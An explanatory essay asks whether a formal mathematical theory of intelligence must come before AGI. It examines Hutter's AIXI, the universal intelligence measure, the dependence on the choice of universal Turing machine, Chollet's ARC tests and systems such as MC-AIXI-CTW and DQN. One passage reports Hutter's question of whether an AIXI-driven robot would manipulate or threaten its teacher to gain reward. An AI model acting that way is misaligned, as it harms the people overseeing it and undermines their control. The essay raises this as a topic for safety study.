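# Must a formal mathematical theory of general intelligence come before building AGI?

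## What the question asks and what a formal theory of intelligence looks like

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the wide range of intellectual tasks that people can do. Researchers disagree about the exact threshold and about how to reach it. One camp holds that researchers should work out a mathematical theory of general intelligence before building AGI, or at least use such a theory as a guide while building it. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, began the best-developed theory of this kind around 2000. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter wrote that the lack of agreement on what intelligence is had led to circular arguments and slowed progress. The other camp points out that progress so far has come from experiment, computing power and data, with theory following later. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues,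 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what may follow AGI, attributes the field's recent success to training ever larger models on ever more data. Hutter co-wrote that report, so the two camps may disagree less than their stated positions suggest.

### Three claims in one question

The question of whether theory must come first combines three claims. The *definition claim* is that nobody can build AGI until someone has formally defined intelligence. The *design claim* is that builders must derive AGI from a formal theory, or at least use one as a guide. The *safety claim* is that people can make AGI safe only if a formal theory comes first.

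A person can accept one of these claims without accepting the others. A definition of intelligence might be necessary for knowing when AGI has arrived but no help in building it. An engineer might also rely on a theory of how prediction errors shrink as data grows without having any view on what the word "intelligence" means. And someone might reject both the definition claim and the design claim because they expect trial and error to produce a working machine, yet still think trial and error is a bad way to find out whether a very capable machine does what its owners intend.

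All three claims involve a formal theory, and they are hard to judge without an example. Hutter's theory, universal AI, centres on an ideal agent called AIXI.

### AIXI, built up from its parts

An agent and an environment take turns. In each cycle the agent acts, and the environment sends back an observation and a numerical reward. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give a coin game as an example. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses how many heads will show. A right guess wins both coins and a wrong one wins nothing. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the winnings, a dollar or nothing, are the reward. With fair coins the best policy is to guess one head every time, since that happens in half of all tosses. With biased coins another guess may win more often, and a good player eventually notices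 and switches. The agent always aims to collect as much reward as possible, but since the environment determines what earns reward, the same set-up covers chess, driving a car or proving theorems.

The hard part is that the agent does not know which environment it is in. To deal with this, Hutter used Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. Nearly everybody continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but Legg and Hutter point out that the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same first four numbers and then 58. Both rules fit these four numbers, and people prefer 10 because the rule behind it is simpler. Solomonoff expressed that preference mathematically. His method considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. This weight is the chance that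 a run of fair coin tosses would spell out that program. The method then predicts by weighted vote and drops any program that new data contradict.

The method learns fast. Leike and Hutter (2015) report in *On the Computability of AIXI* that if a predictor that already knows the true probabilities makes E errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most E errors plus a term that grows like the square root of E. If E rises a hundredfold, the limit on the extra errors rises about tenfold. This guarantee holds for any data source whose probabilities a computer could calculate.

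Solomonoff's predictor only observes, like someone predicting the paths of the planets. A chess player also acts, and each move changes what happens next. Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), which Hutter supervised, recounts how Hutter extended this passive theory to agents that act by combining it with sequential decision theory, the mathematics of choosing actions whose effects play out over time. For each possible action, the resulting agent considers how its environment might respond, what it would do next, and so on to the end of its life. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

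Hutter writes the simplest version in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The letter *q* stands for a program, a candidate description of the environment, and ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits, so the last term is Solomonoff's weight. *U* is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program; the choice of *U* fixes how long each program is. The condition under the last sum keeps only the programs that output exactly the given observations *o* and rewards *r* when *U* runs them on the agent's actions *a*. Some of these observations and rewards have already happened, and AIXI learns only by eliminating programs that get them wrong. The others lie in the future, and the sums range over every possibility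 for them.

The square bracket holds the total reward from the present cycle, *k*, to the last one, *m*. To its left, maxima and sums alternate in time order. Each sum averages over what the environment might send back, and each maximum selects the agent's best action at that point. A chess program searches in much the same way, but it assumes the opponent will make the most damaging reply, whereas AIXI takes a weighted average over replies. The "arg max" at the far left returns the first action on the best branch, which AIXI then performs.

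Suppose, for example, that only two programs fit the history so far, one 3 bits long and the other 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, and dividing each by their sum, 5/32, gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. One cycle is left. Action A gives a reward of 1 if the 3-bit program is the true one, action B gives a reward of 3 if the 5-bit program is, and each gives 0 otherwise. A is then worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and B is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so AIXI picks A. (Hutter's equation skips the division, but the choice is the same because 1/8 is still greater than 3/32.) AIXI would prefer B only if B's reward were above 4.

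If, before choosing, AIXI receives an observation that the 3-bit program could not have produced, it rules out that program and gives all the weight to the 5-bit program. A is then worth nothing and B is worth 3, so AIXI picks B.

Planning matters when the agent has a spare cycle before it bets. Suppose it can use that cycle, for no reward, to look at something that reveals which program is true. Looking before betting gives an expected reward of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, against 0.8 for betting on A without looking, so AIXI looks. Hutter did not have to add a rule for curiosity. Genewein and colleagues explain that exploration follows from maximising expected reward over the long run, and that it stops once the agent has nothing useful left to find out.

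### A score for any agent

The same ingredients yield a way of scoring every other agent. Legg and Hutter define the *universal intelligence measure* of an agent π as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu\in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

Here μ is an environment, and *E* is the set of all computable environments (those a computer could simulate) whose rewards never add up to more than 1. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in μ. *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, meaning the length of the shortest program that describes it. An agent's score is its expected reward summed over every environment in *E*, with simpler environments counting for more.

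The measure ranks agents mostly as one would hope. Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, scores very low because the one environment in which it excels carries little weight. It is beaten by a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward and tries something random one time in ten. AIXI gets the highest score, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to match AIXI's equations. The measure does define intelligence without reference to human beings, although critics can fairly object that it averages over worlds nobody will inhabit.

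### What Hutter and others have proved, and why no computer can run AIXI

AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with Solomonoff's weights, but another agent may well do better in a particular environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. "Yes" wins the note and "No" loses it, so any sensible player soon says "Yes" every time. In the thirteenth round, the questioner shoots anyone who says "Yes". A player who had failed to notice the pattern might survive by luck, but that would not make them more intelligent than the player who noticed it.

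Legg's thesis gives two further results, which he describes as the strongest known for a completely general agent. The first is that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means no other agent does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. The second is that AIXI's behaviour converges to the best possible wherever a general agent's can, though *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports a later correction, that badly chosen starting weights can prevent this. Legg reports that a guarantee of *rapid* convergence, like the one for Solomonoff induction, is impossible in some settings and an open question in others. Hutter expected reasoning, creativity and much else to emerge from the equation, but conceded in 2012 that he had proved only some of this.

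None of this can be run as a program. To apply the weights exactly, a computer would have to find every program that reproduces the history, and there are infinitely many to check. Some run forever without producing the next output, and no procedure can always tell which ones will. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable for the same reason, so nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly either. Even if the weights could be computed, the planning would be infeasible in practice. With just two possible actions and two possible responses per cycle, looking 50 cycles ahead means checking 4⁵⁰ futures, or about 10³⁰.

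Uncomputability comes in degrees. A quantity is *limit computable* if a program can print a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, even though nobody can tell when they have settled. In 2012 Hutter described AIXI as limit computable, but three years later Leike and Hutter showed that under the usual definition, an agent with an endless future is not even that. One problem is that it is difficult to establish that two actions have exactly the same value, even though either would then do. The other is that the usual formula for an endless future rests on the assumption that the agent survives forever. Leike and Hutter avoided both problems by redefining value step by step and accepting an agent whose expected reward is within a small margin of the best. That agent is limit computable. They wanted this result because they thought an ideal that no ordinary computation could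 approach would be useless as a guide to practical research.

*Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2001) describes an older, cruder remedy, which limits computing time to *t* and program length to *l*. The resulting agent is superior to any other agent within the same limits, but running it takes time of the order of *t* × 2ˡ, so each extra bit of permitted program length doubles the running time.

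### What Hutter says the theory is for

Hutter offers AIXI as a target for practical general-purpose programs, not as a blueprint. In 2012 he called it "a gold standard for intelligent agents" and said he believed that rigorous foundations would speed up progress towards AGI. Temperature, energy and infinity were once vague notions, and in his view making such a notion precise has usually advanced its field greatly. He also thought that practical intelligent machines might arrive when researchers working down from a general principle met those working up from existing algorithms, and he was encouraged that simplified versions of AIXI had learned to play simple games. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, the 2024 textbook by Hutter, Quarel and Catt, still presents AIXI as a gold standard.

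A formal theory can be useful as a target and a source of speed, but neither benefit makes it a precondition for building AGI. In his case for the theory, Hutter does not claim that nobody can build AGI without it. He comes closest to putting theory first when he discusses safety. He imagines a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain at large in society and asks, among other things, whether it would manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. He says that some of these questions need rigorous study before anyone risks the experiment.

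His collaborators are equally restrained. Legg hopes in his thesis that theories like AIXI will "someday guide us" to powerful programs that a computer can run. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, say that the field will lack reliable ways of measuring its progress until it has a more precise definition of intelligence. This is weaker than the definition claim, since people can make progress they cannot measure. In 2026 Hutter and Legg co-authored the DeepMind report with Genewein and colleagues, which says that universal AI is not the main driver of modern AI and that practical superintelligence may come before anyone has unified the theory. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not by itself tell an engineer how to build a modern combustion engine. This position is hard to reconcile with the strict form of the design claim.

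### Who holds the stronger view

The strict view would be that nobody can build AGI without a formal mathematical theory of intelligence. A few writers come close to this view. Ben Goertzel, a longtime AGI researcher, complains in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) that no theory yet guides AGI design as precisely as aerodynamics guides aircraft design. But he calls building from his own theory "a highly viable approach", which allows that other approaches might work.

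The physicist David Deutsch insists more strongly that a theory must come first, but he is less insistent that it be mathematical. In a 2012 essay, part of which the Oxford Martin School reproduces, he wrote that the laws of physics make AGI possible but that the field had made no progress in six decades. According to io9's *Will philosophy unlock the puzzle that is artificial intelligence?*, he thought the breakthrough would be a new understanding of how human cognition works, with philosophers leading the way. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, also says that the field needs a theory, in his case a scientific one. Because a test score cannot show how a machine got its answers, he wants experiments that can tell a general method from a narrow one.

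In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) accept the premise of the design claim but draw a more pessimistic conclusion. They argue that computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models, so no amount of computing will reproduce human intelligence without an adequate model of it. They also argue that such a model is impossible, because minds and their surroundings are *non-ergodic*. This roughly means that an average across many cases may not hold for a single case followed over time. Their example is a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal chance. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5% a round, but over many rounds almost every individual player loses about 5% a round. If intelligence is like this, only far more complicated, then success on past data does not guarantee success in the future.

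The weak step in the argument is from "nobody can model the human mind" to "nobody can build a machine that does what minds do". AGI has to do what minds do, and a machine might manage that without copying a brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this performance depends on the whole living system, and that impressive benchmark scores owe much to test questions leaking into the training data. Leakage does happen, but it cannot explain answers that nobody had. Genewein and colleagues list several, including faster algorithms for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) and a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can blow up in finite time. One such result does not amount to general intelligence, but the people who built those systems did so without a mathematical model of a mathematician's mind.

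## Whether intelligence must be defined before it can be built

The fullest case for defining intelligence first comes from Hutter, in his 2012 review of universal AI. He did not number its steps, but they amount to four premises:

1. AI researchers do not agree on what intelligence is.
2. This disagreement has held up progress towards AGI.
3. Making a vague concept precise usually brings a leap forward in its field, as it did with sets, energy and temperature.
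4. A simple formal definition of rational intelligence is possible.

Hutter concludes that researchers should find such a definition and work from it. Even if all four premises are true, they show only that a definition would help. The definition claim is the stronger claim that nobody can build AGI without one.

### How well the premises hold up

Researchers disagree about how to define intelligence. Legg and Hutter collected some seventy informal definitions, and Hutter lists several reasons why most AI researchers avoid the subject: it is old and politically charged, programs for a single task do not need it, and computer scientists mostly care more about algorithms than foundations.

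It is much less clear that the disagreement slowed anyone down. Hutter's evidence is that arguments went in circles and research programmes without firm foundations collapsed easily. But in the same article he says "the real problem" was that early AI relied on logical deduction instead of learning from data, and he allows that some abandoned methods may only have lacked computing power, which a shared definition would not have supplied. The field has also advanced very quickly since 2012, although researchers still do not agree on what intelligence is.

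Hutter's historical examples show that formal definitions are valuable, but the definitions often came long after people had put the ideas to use. His list includes infinitesimals, the vanishingly small quantities of early calculus. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus in the seventeenth century, and mathematicians and astronomers used it successfully for about 150 years before anyone gave it rigorous foundations. Fahrenheit was making good thermometers more than a century before Kelvin defined absolute temperature in 1848. Some fields have also made progress without an agreed definition. Biologists worked out the structure of DNA, for example, although they still do not agree on what life is.

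Hutter uses analogies to argue that intelligence may have a simple definition. Repeating the rule *z* → *z*² + *c* produces endlessly detailed fractals, and the complexity of chemistry emerges from a compact physical theory. These examples show that complicated things can have short descriptions, but not that intelligence has one. Hutter concedes that a model of human intelligence will probably be messy, so he bases his argument on ideal rational behaviour instead. His best evidence is AIXI. He called it complete because it leaves nothing to fill in, whereas Bayesian statistics requires the user to choose a *prior*, the weight each hypothesis has before any data arrive.

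### The choice of universal Turing machine

AIXI leaves open the choice of universal Turing machine *U*. That choice affects how long each program is, and AIXI's weights depend on those lengths. Hutter wrote that "any reasonable *U*" would do.

For pure prediction, the choice of universal machine matters little. Any universal machine can run another's programs through a translator of fixed length, so switching machines changes the length of the shortest program for any data, and the number of prediction errors, by no more than a constant. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that no such bound holds for AIXI, which also chooses actions.

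The two-program example from the previous section shows how the choice of *U* matters. Action A gave a reward of 1 if the 3-bit program was true, action B gave a reward of 3 if the 5-bit program was true, and AIXI chose A. If a different *U* swaps the lengths while the evidence and rewards stay the same, the program favouring A takes 5 bits and the program favouring B takes 3, so their probabilities become 0.2 and 0.8. A is then worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and B is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, so AIXI chooses B.

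An agent that could gather evidence before betting would soon recover from this. The problem is more serious when the weights make gathering evidence seem too dangerous. Leike and Hutter construct what they call a *dogmatic prior* for any policy (a rule for choosing actions) that a computer could follow. This prior puts most of the weight on a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again after the agent first departs from it. AIXI never departs, so it never sees any evidence that the threat is false.

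Suppose the threatening world holds 10/11 of the weight and everything else holds 1/11, and the value of a policy runs from 0 to 1. The expected value of departing from the policy is then at most 1/11, or about 0.09, even if departing would in fact bring the maximum reward. AIXI keeps following the policy if it expects more than that from it. Leike and Hutter apply this to a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. With a prior that is dogmatic about a policy of getting only every third bit right, AIXI gets an average reward of 1/3, while random guessing would get 1/2.

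"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" constructs an *indifference prior* for an agent with a fixed lifetime. Every program on the machine that defines this prior begins with a string of bits that scrambles the agent's actions, and all possible scramblings have equal weight. AIXI therefore expects the same spread of results whatever it does, so every policy counts as optimal.

These results carry over to the universal intelligence measure, which also depends on *U*. For a suitable *U*, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score close to the minimum when measured with another machine. Switching *U* can therefore reverse the ranking of two agents, whereas switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit never changes which of two objects is hotter.

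Leike and Hutter also showed that AIXI's Pareto optimality means very little, because every policy is Pareto optimal. For any policy and any rival that differs from it, there is a computable world that runs normally until the two first choose different actions, then gives a reward of 1 forever for the original policy's choice and 0 forever for the rival's. The rival gets less reward in that world, so it cannot match the original in every world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) illustrates how little Pareto optimality guarantees in practice by noting that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by universal AI, which, unlike Google's system, would not start out knowing a good deal about roads.

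### Replies to the objection

Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs should count as unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to rank machines by how briefly they can simulate one another, but the calculation he needed has no stable answer. Another idea is to allow only machines that need short translators to and from some reference machine, but the same problem then applies to choosing the reference machine. This rule may also exclude little, since the dogmatic machine in the 10/11 example needs only about four extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs.

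Another option is to change the agent. Tor Lattimore designed one called BayesExp that explores more than AIXI does. Averaged over time, its performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whatever the choice of *U*. But BayesExp has to take actions that it expects to be dangerous or to lose it a lot of reward. An agent can also meet this standard by walking into a trap, because once it is inside, no other policy would do better.

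AIXI still has some guarantees. It learns to predict the rewards of the policy it follows, though not of policies it never tries. A similar agent will learn to act optimally if it plans far enough ahead and considers only worlds where it can see the whole situation and no mistake is permanent. Leike and Hutter still think AIXI may serve as a gold standard, but they describe it as a relative theory that depends on *U*. Hutter's claim that a simple formal definition is possible is therefore only partly right. He has written one down, but what it counts as intelligent depends on the choice of *U*, which nobody knows how to make.

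### Wang and Goertzel on what to define

AGI researchers also disagree about what a definition should capture. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, argues for defining intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Hutter treats limits on time and memory as a practical matter to deal with once the ideal is clear, whereas Wang thinks they are the reason anything needs intelligence at all. A chess player with unlimited computing time could follow every line of play to the end and would not need judgement.

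Wang's definition is in words, but it has shaped the program he builds, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System. Each of the system's beliefs has two numbers, one for how often the evidence has been favourable and one for how much evidence there is. If three of four observed swans were white, "swans are white" gets a frequency of 3/4 and, on the usual setting, a confidence of 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Observing more swans raises the confidence but never to 1, so new evidence can always change the belief. Wang agrees with Hutter that the definition matters early, because researchers with different definitions are in effect pursuing different goals, but he does not think it has to describe an ideal agent with unlimited computing power.

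Goertzel has proposed formal measures too. In 2010 he suggested weighting environments and goals by how likely a particular agent is to face them, and dividing by the computing power the agent uses. But he does not treat a definition as a precondition for building AGI, and his projects combine several methods in one system. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2007 book chapter, he and Cassio Pennachin argue that the best way to build one aspect of mind in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it inside an integrated system. If so, much of the difficulty lies in making the parts work together, and a definition of the whole gives only limited help with that. They also admit that none of the approaches in the book had yet been "terribly successful" at AGI.

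### What researchers at AGI-09 expected

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a small survey that gives some idea of how common these views were. It covered 21 people at the AGI-09 conference in Washington in March 2009. Eleven were academics, including six PhD students. Six led research, three at independent AI organisations and three at information technology organisations. Two were researchers at major corporations, one was an administrator at a non-profit organisation, and one was a software patent attorney. Seventeen of the 21 said they were actively doing AI research.

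The participants considered which technical approach would lead to human-level AI. The options were mathematical theory, probability theory, uncertain logic, neural networks, evolutionary learning, nonlinear dynamics, a big store of knowledge entered by hand, or an integrative design combining several of these. No specific approach had strong support from more than a few people. Probability theory had the most support, and the summary gives no separate count for mathematical theory. The participants strongly agreed that combining approaches was better than relying on one, which is closer to Goertzel's position than to Hutter's.

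Many participants were closer to Hutter in their views on money, though. Most did not expect funding of $100 billion a year to make a big difference. Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated researchers, and one said that AGI "requires more theoretical study than real investment". Another thought that better tools mattered most and would take time to mature whatever the budget. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* notes that a typo gave some participants a figure of $1 billion instead, but the extra money moved the predictions by only a few years. The majority's judgement that money would matter little now looks mistaken, given how much of the later progress came from expensive computing.

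The median participant gave AI a 10% chance of passing a Turing test by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. In a Turing test, a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. The interviewers encouraged participants who asked to think of an hour-long version, since a chatbot might pass a five-minute test by trickery. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute tests took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The five-minute test is easier, but this result came 15 years before 2040, the median participant's date for a 50% chance.

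Nobody asked the participants whether a theory had to come before AGI. Someone can expect theoretical breakthroughs to matter more than money without believing that a formal definition is necessary. The sample was also tiny and, as AI Impacts points out, people who attend an AGI conference are probably unusually optimistic about AGI. The survey is weak evidence about whether intelligence must be defined first, but it shows that even committed AGI researchers had not settled on a mathematical route.

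### Chollet's measure and the ARC tests

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). High scores alone do not show intelligence, because developers can reach almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A program that has memorised every answer to an exam gets full marks but has learned nothing that would help it answer new questions.

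Leaving out some details, his measure is

$$\text{intelligence}\;\approx\;\operatorname*{average}_{\text{tasks}}\;\frac{\text{skill}\times\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution the training examples don't reveal. Priors are the useful knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the useful information it receives while learning. If two systems reach the same skill on the same task, but one needed ten times as much knowledge and experience in total, its score on that task is a tenth of the other's. Chollet also wants tests to cover the tasks people can do and to assume roughly the knowledge people are born with, whereas Hutter wanted a measure that made no reference to humans.

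Like Legg and Hutter's measure, Chollet's full definition relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate it exactly. He created the ARC tests as a practical substitute. Each puzzle in the original version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers helps little. ARC-AGI-2 uses harder puzzles of the same type. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal by playing.

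ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 tests, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. People can solve all of the ARC-AGI-3 games. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. It did this partly by writing each game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand.

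The latest results, which Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports, came out on December 4. Four teams scored above 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 test, and the best reached 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. On ARC-AGI-3, the scores of the leading commercial models depend heavily on the test set-up:

| Model | Standard set-up | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |
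| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The provider adapter also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI had pointed out the effect in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but the company's GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with the two settings on. Even when a test follows from a clear definition, its users still have to make choices that can change the ranking, much like the choice of *U* in Legg and Hutter's measure.

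### What the ARC results imply for the definition claim

Chollet's definition was useful because it identified a weakness that high scores on other tests had hidden and gave thousands of teams something to aim at. But the successful entrants did not need to derive their systems from it. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard and 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. It uses an open-source language model. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, separate agents write and test candidate programs, and another program revises their answers. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, each agent keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out. Frieder credits the results to many complementary engineering choices, with no single decisive component.

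A defender of the definition claim can reply that none of these systems is AGI, and can make a good case on efficiency, because counting moves in a game leaves out everything a model learned in training. Mithil Vakde, an independent researcher, argues that the tests remain unsolved when judged by data efficiency, excluding large language models and methods that use lots of artificial training data. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network trained from scratch on the puzzles alone in 90 minutes. It scored 44% on the original test and only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. By Chollet's formula, a model's earlier training should count against it, but nobody has worked out by how much.

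So people can still say that AGI has not arrived, and some do. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the ARC results impressive but not proof of AGI, and challenges claims by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that the model is AGI. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and an October 2026 article in EconoTimes points out that puzzle scores don't show whether Astra meets that definition. ARC Prize is already preparing a fourth test, for early 2027, of whether machines can come up with new ideas. A shared definition would help to settle when AGI has arrived, but OpenAI built Astra without one.

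## Whether working systems can be derived from the theory

The design claim is easiest to judge by looking at a system derived from universal AI. Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues built the best-known one, a program called MC-AIXI-CTW, and described it in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009).

### Scaling AIXI down

No computer can carry out either part of AIXI, the weighing of programs or the search through possible futures, so Veness and colleagues had to replace each with a method that takes little computation.

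For learning, they replaced programs with *prediction suffix trees*, which predict the next bit of experience from the few bits before it. One tree might use only the last bit, while another also uses the bit before it whenever the last bit was 0. For each pattern it distinguishes, a tree counts how often 0 and 1 came next. If a pattern has been followed by 1 three times and by 0 once, the tree estimates the chance that 1 comes next as (3 + ½)/(4 + 1) = 0.7. A technique from data compression, context tree weighting, then mixes the predictions of all trees up to a fixed depth and gives simpler trees more weight, much as Solomonoff induction does with shorter programs. There are enormously many trees, but they share branches, so a computer can calculate the exact mixture quickly.

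For planning, they adapted a method that had done well in computer Go. The agent uses its learned model to simulate a few hundred or a few thousand futures. It mostly tries actions that have looked good so far, but keeps returning to neglected ones. With enough samples, its estimates approach the values a full search would give.

The same program then learned several small games without being given the rules. At TicTacToe, against an opponent who moved at random, it came close to the best possible play after 500,000 cycles, using 2,500 simulated futures and about four seconds per move. In Kuhn Poker, a three-card game in which bluffing matters, it earned nearly 1/18 per round after five million cycles, the highest average reward possible against its opponent's equilibrium strategy. Pacman was much harder. The agent could see only the walls next to it and whatever lay in its line of sight,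 and it could faintly smell food. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

A working program can be derived from the theory, and on the smaller games it matched or beat the two rival learning programs that Veness and colleagues tested. It is harder to say how much the theory contributed, since both substitutes already existed and AIXI provided the reason for combining them. The program also lost AIXI's ability to explore without a special rule. Planning far enough ahead to do this took too much computation, so the researchers made the agent move at random some of the time. They also thought it unrealistic to expect this version to cope with real images or sound, because suffix trees would need far too much experience.

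### The arcade games

In his 2012 review, Hutter wrote that there were hundreds of 1980s arcade games besides Pacman, and that it would be sensational if one algorithm learned them all by trial and error. He thought this was feasible for a variant of MC-AIXI-CTW.

Three years later a single algorithm did learn dozens of games, but it was a neural network. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) describes DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN, which played 49 Atari games with the same design and settings. It received only the screen pixels, the score and the list of available actions. DQN beat earlier machine learning methods on 43 of the games. On a scale where random play is 0% and a professional player's level is 100%, it scored above 75% on more than half of them. In Breakout it learned to tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind the bricks.

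DQN estimates how much future reward each action will bring and corrects its estimates as it plays. Suppose the network estimates that a move is worth 8 points. The move earns 1 point, and the network estimates that the best action on the next screen is worth 10. If future points count for 99% of present ones, the move was worth about 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9, so training adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise its estimate toward 10.9.

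This rule comes from mathematics that Richard Bellman worked out in the 1950s and that AIXI also uses. The rule provably finds the right values when a program stores them in a table and tries every action often enough. No such proof covered a large neural network, and earlier attempts to combine the rule with one had often been unstable, so DeepMind's researchers relied on experiment. To reduce the instability, they stored past experience and trained the network on random samples of it, an idea inspired by the brain's hippocampus. When they switched this off, performance collapsed.

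*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015), the paper on DQN, has nineteen authors, including Joel Veness and Shane Legg. Both were among the people who knew universal AI best, and they helped build DQN, its more successful competitor.

### Legg's limit on simple predictors

Legg had already found a mathematical reason to doubt that anyone could turn Solomonoff induction into a short, practical and fully general program. His 2008 thesis covers predictors that a computer can run, with no limit on time, memory or data. A predictor *learns* a sequence of bits if it eventually stops making mistakes.

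For any such predictor, there is a sequence that it gets wrong every time, in which each bit is the opposite of what it predicts. For example, a predictor that starts with 0 and afterwards repeats the last bit it saw will get every bit of the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on wrong, even though the pattern is simple.

Legg used this trick to show that a very general predictor must be complicated. Let *K*(*p*) be the length of the shortest program for a predictor *p*, and suppose that *p* can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to *n* bits. It cannot learn its own opposite sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity above *n*. But a program for the opposite sequence needs only *p* and a short instruction to flip each answer, so its complexity is at most *K*(*p*) plus a constant *c*. Therefore

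$$K(p) > n-c$$

Solomonoff induction escapes this limit because no computer can run it.

Beyond some level of complexity, nobody can even prove that a predictor is this general. Suppose a formal system contained a proof that a particular predictor learns every sequence of up to a million bits of complexity. A short program could go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one of this kind and print the predictor. That program would need the rules of the formal system and a few dozen bits to specify the number one million, which is far less than a million bits in total. But a predictor this general must have a complexity of nearly a million bits, so such a short program couldn't print it, and the proof can't exist. Legg estimated that such proofs become impossible at around 1,000 bits.

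Legg concluded that work on very general predictors must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour". This result comes from the theory itself and is a problem for the strict design claim, but it is no obstacle to deep learning. A trained network can have billions of adjustable numbers, and much of its complexity comes from the training data, so nobody has to write it by hand. Engineers find the network by search and then test it. They have no proof that it will work on everything, but Legg's result does not imply that they need one.

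Despite the theorem, a simple general theory might still exist for the kinds of pattern that the world actually contains, because Legg also showed that the sequences which demand complex predictors are practically impossible to compute. If a program can produce the *n*th bit of a sequence in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, one fixed and simple predictor will eventually learn the sequence. However, that predictor runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, which already comes to about 5 × 10³⁰ steps after 50 bits. A theory that led to working systems would have to include a much faster way to learn.

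### From the thesis to DeepMind

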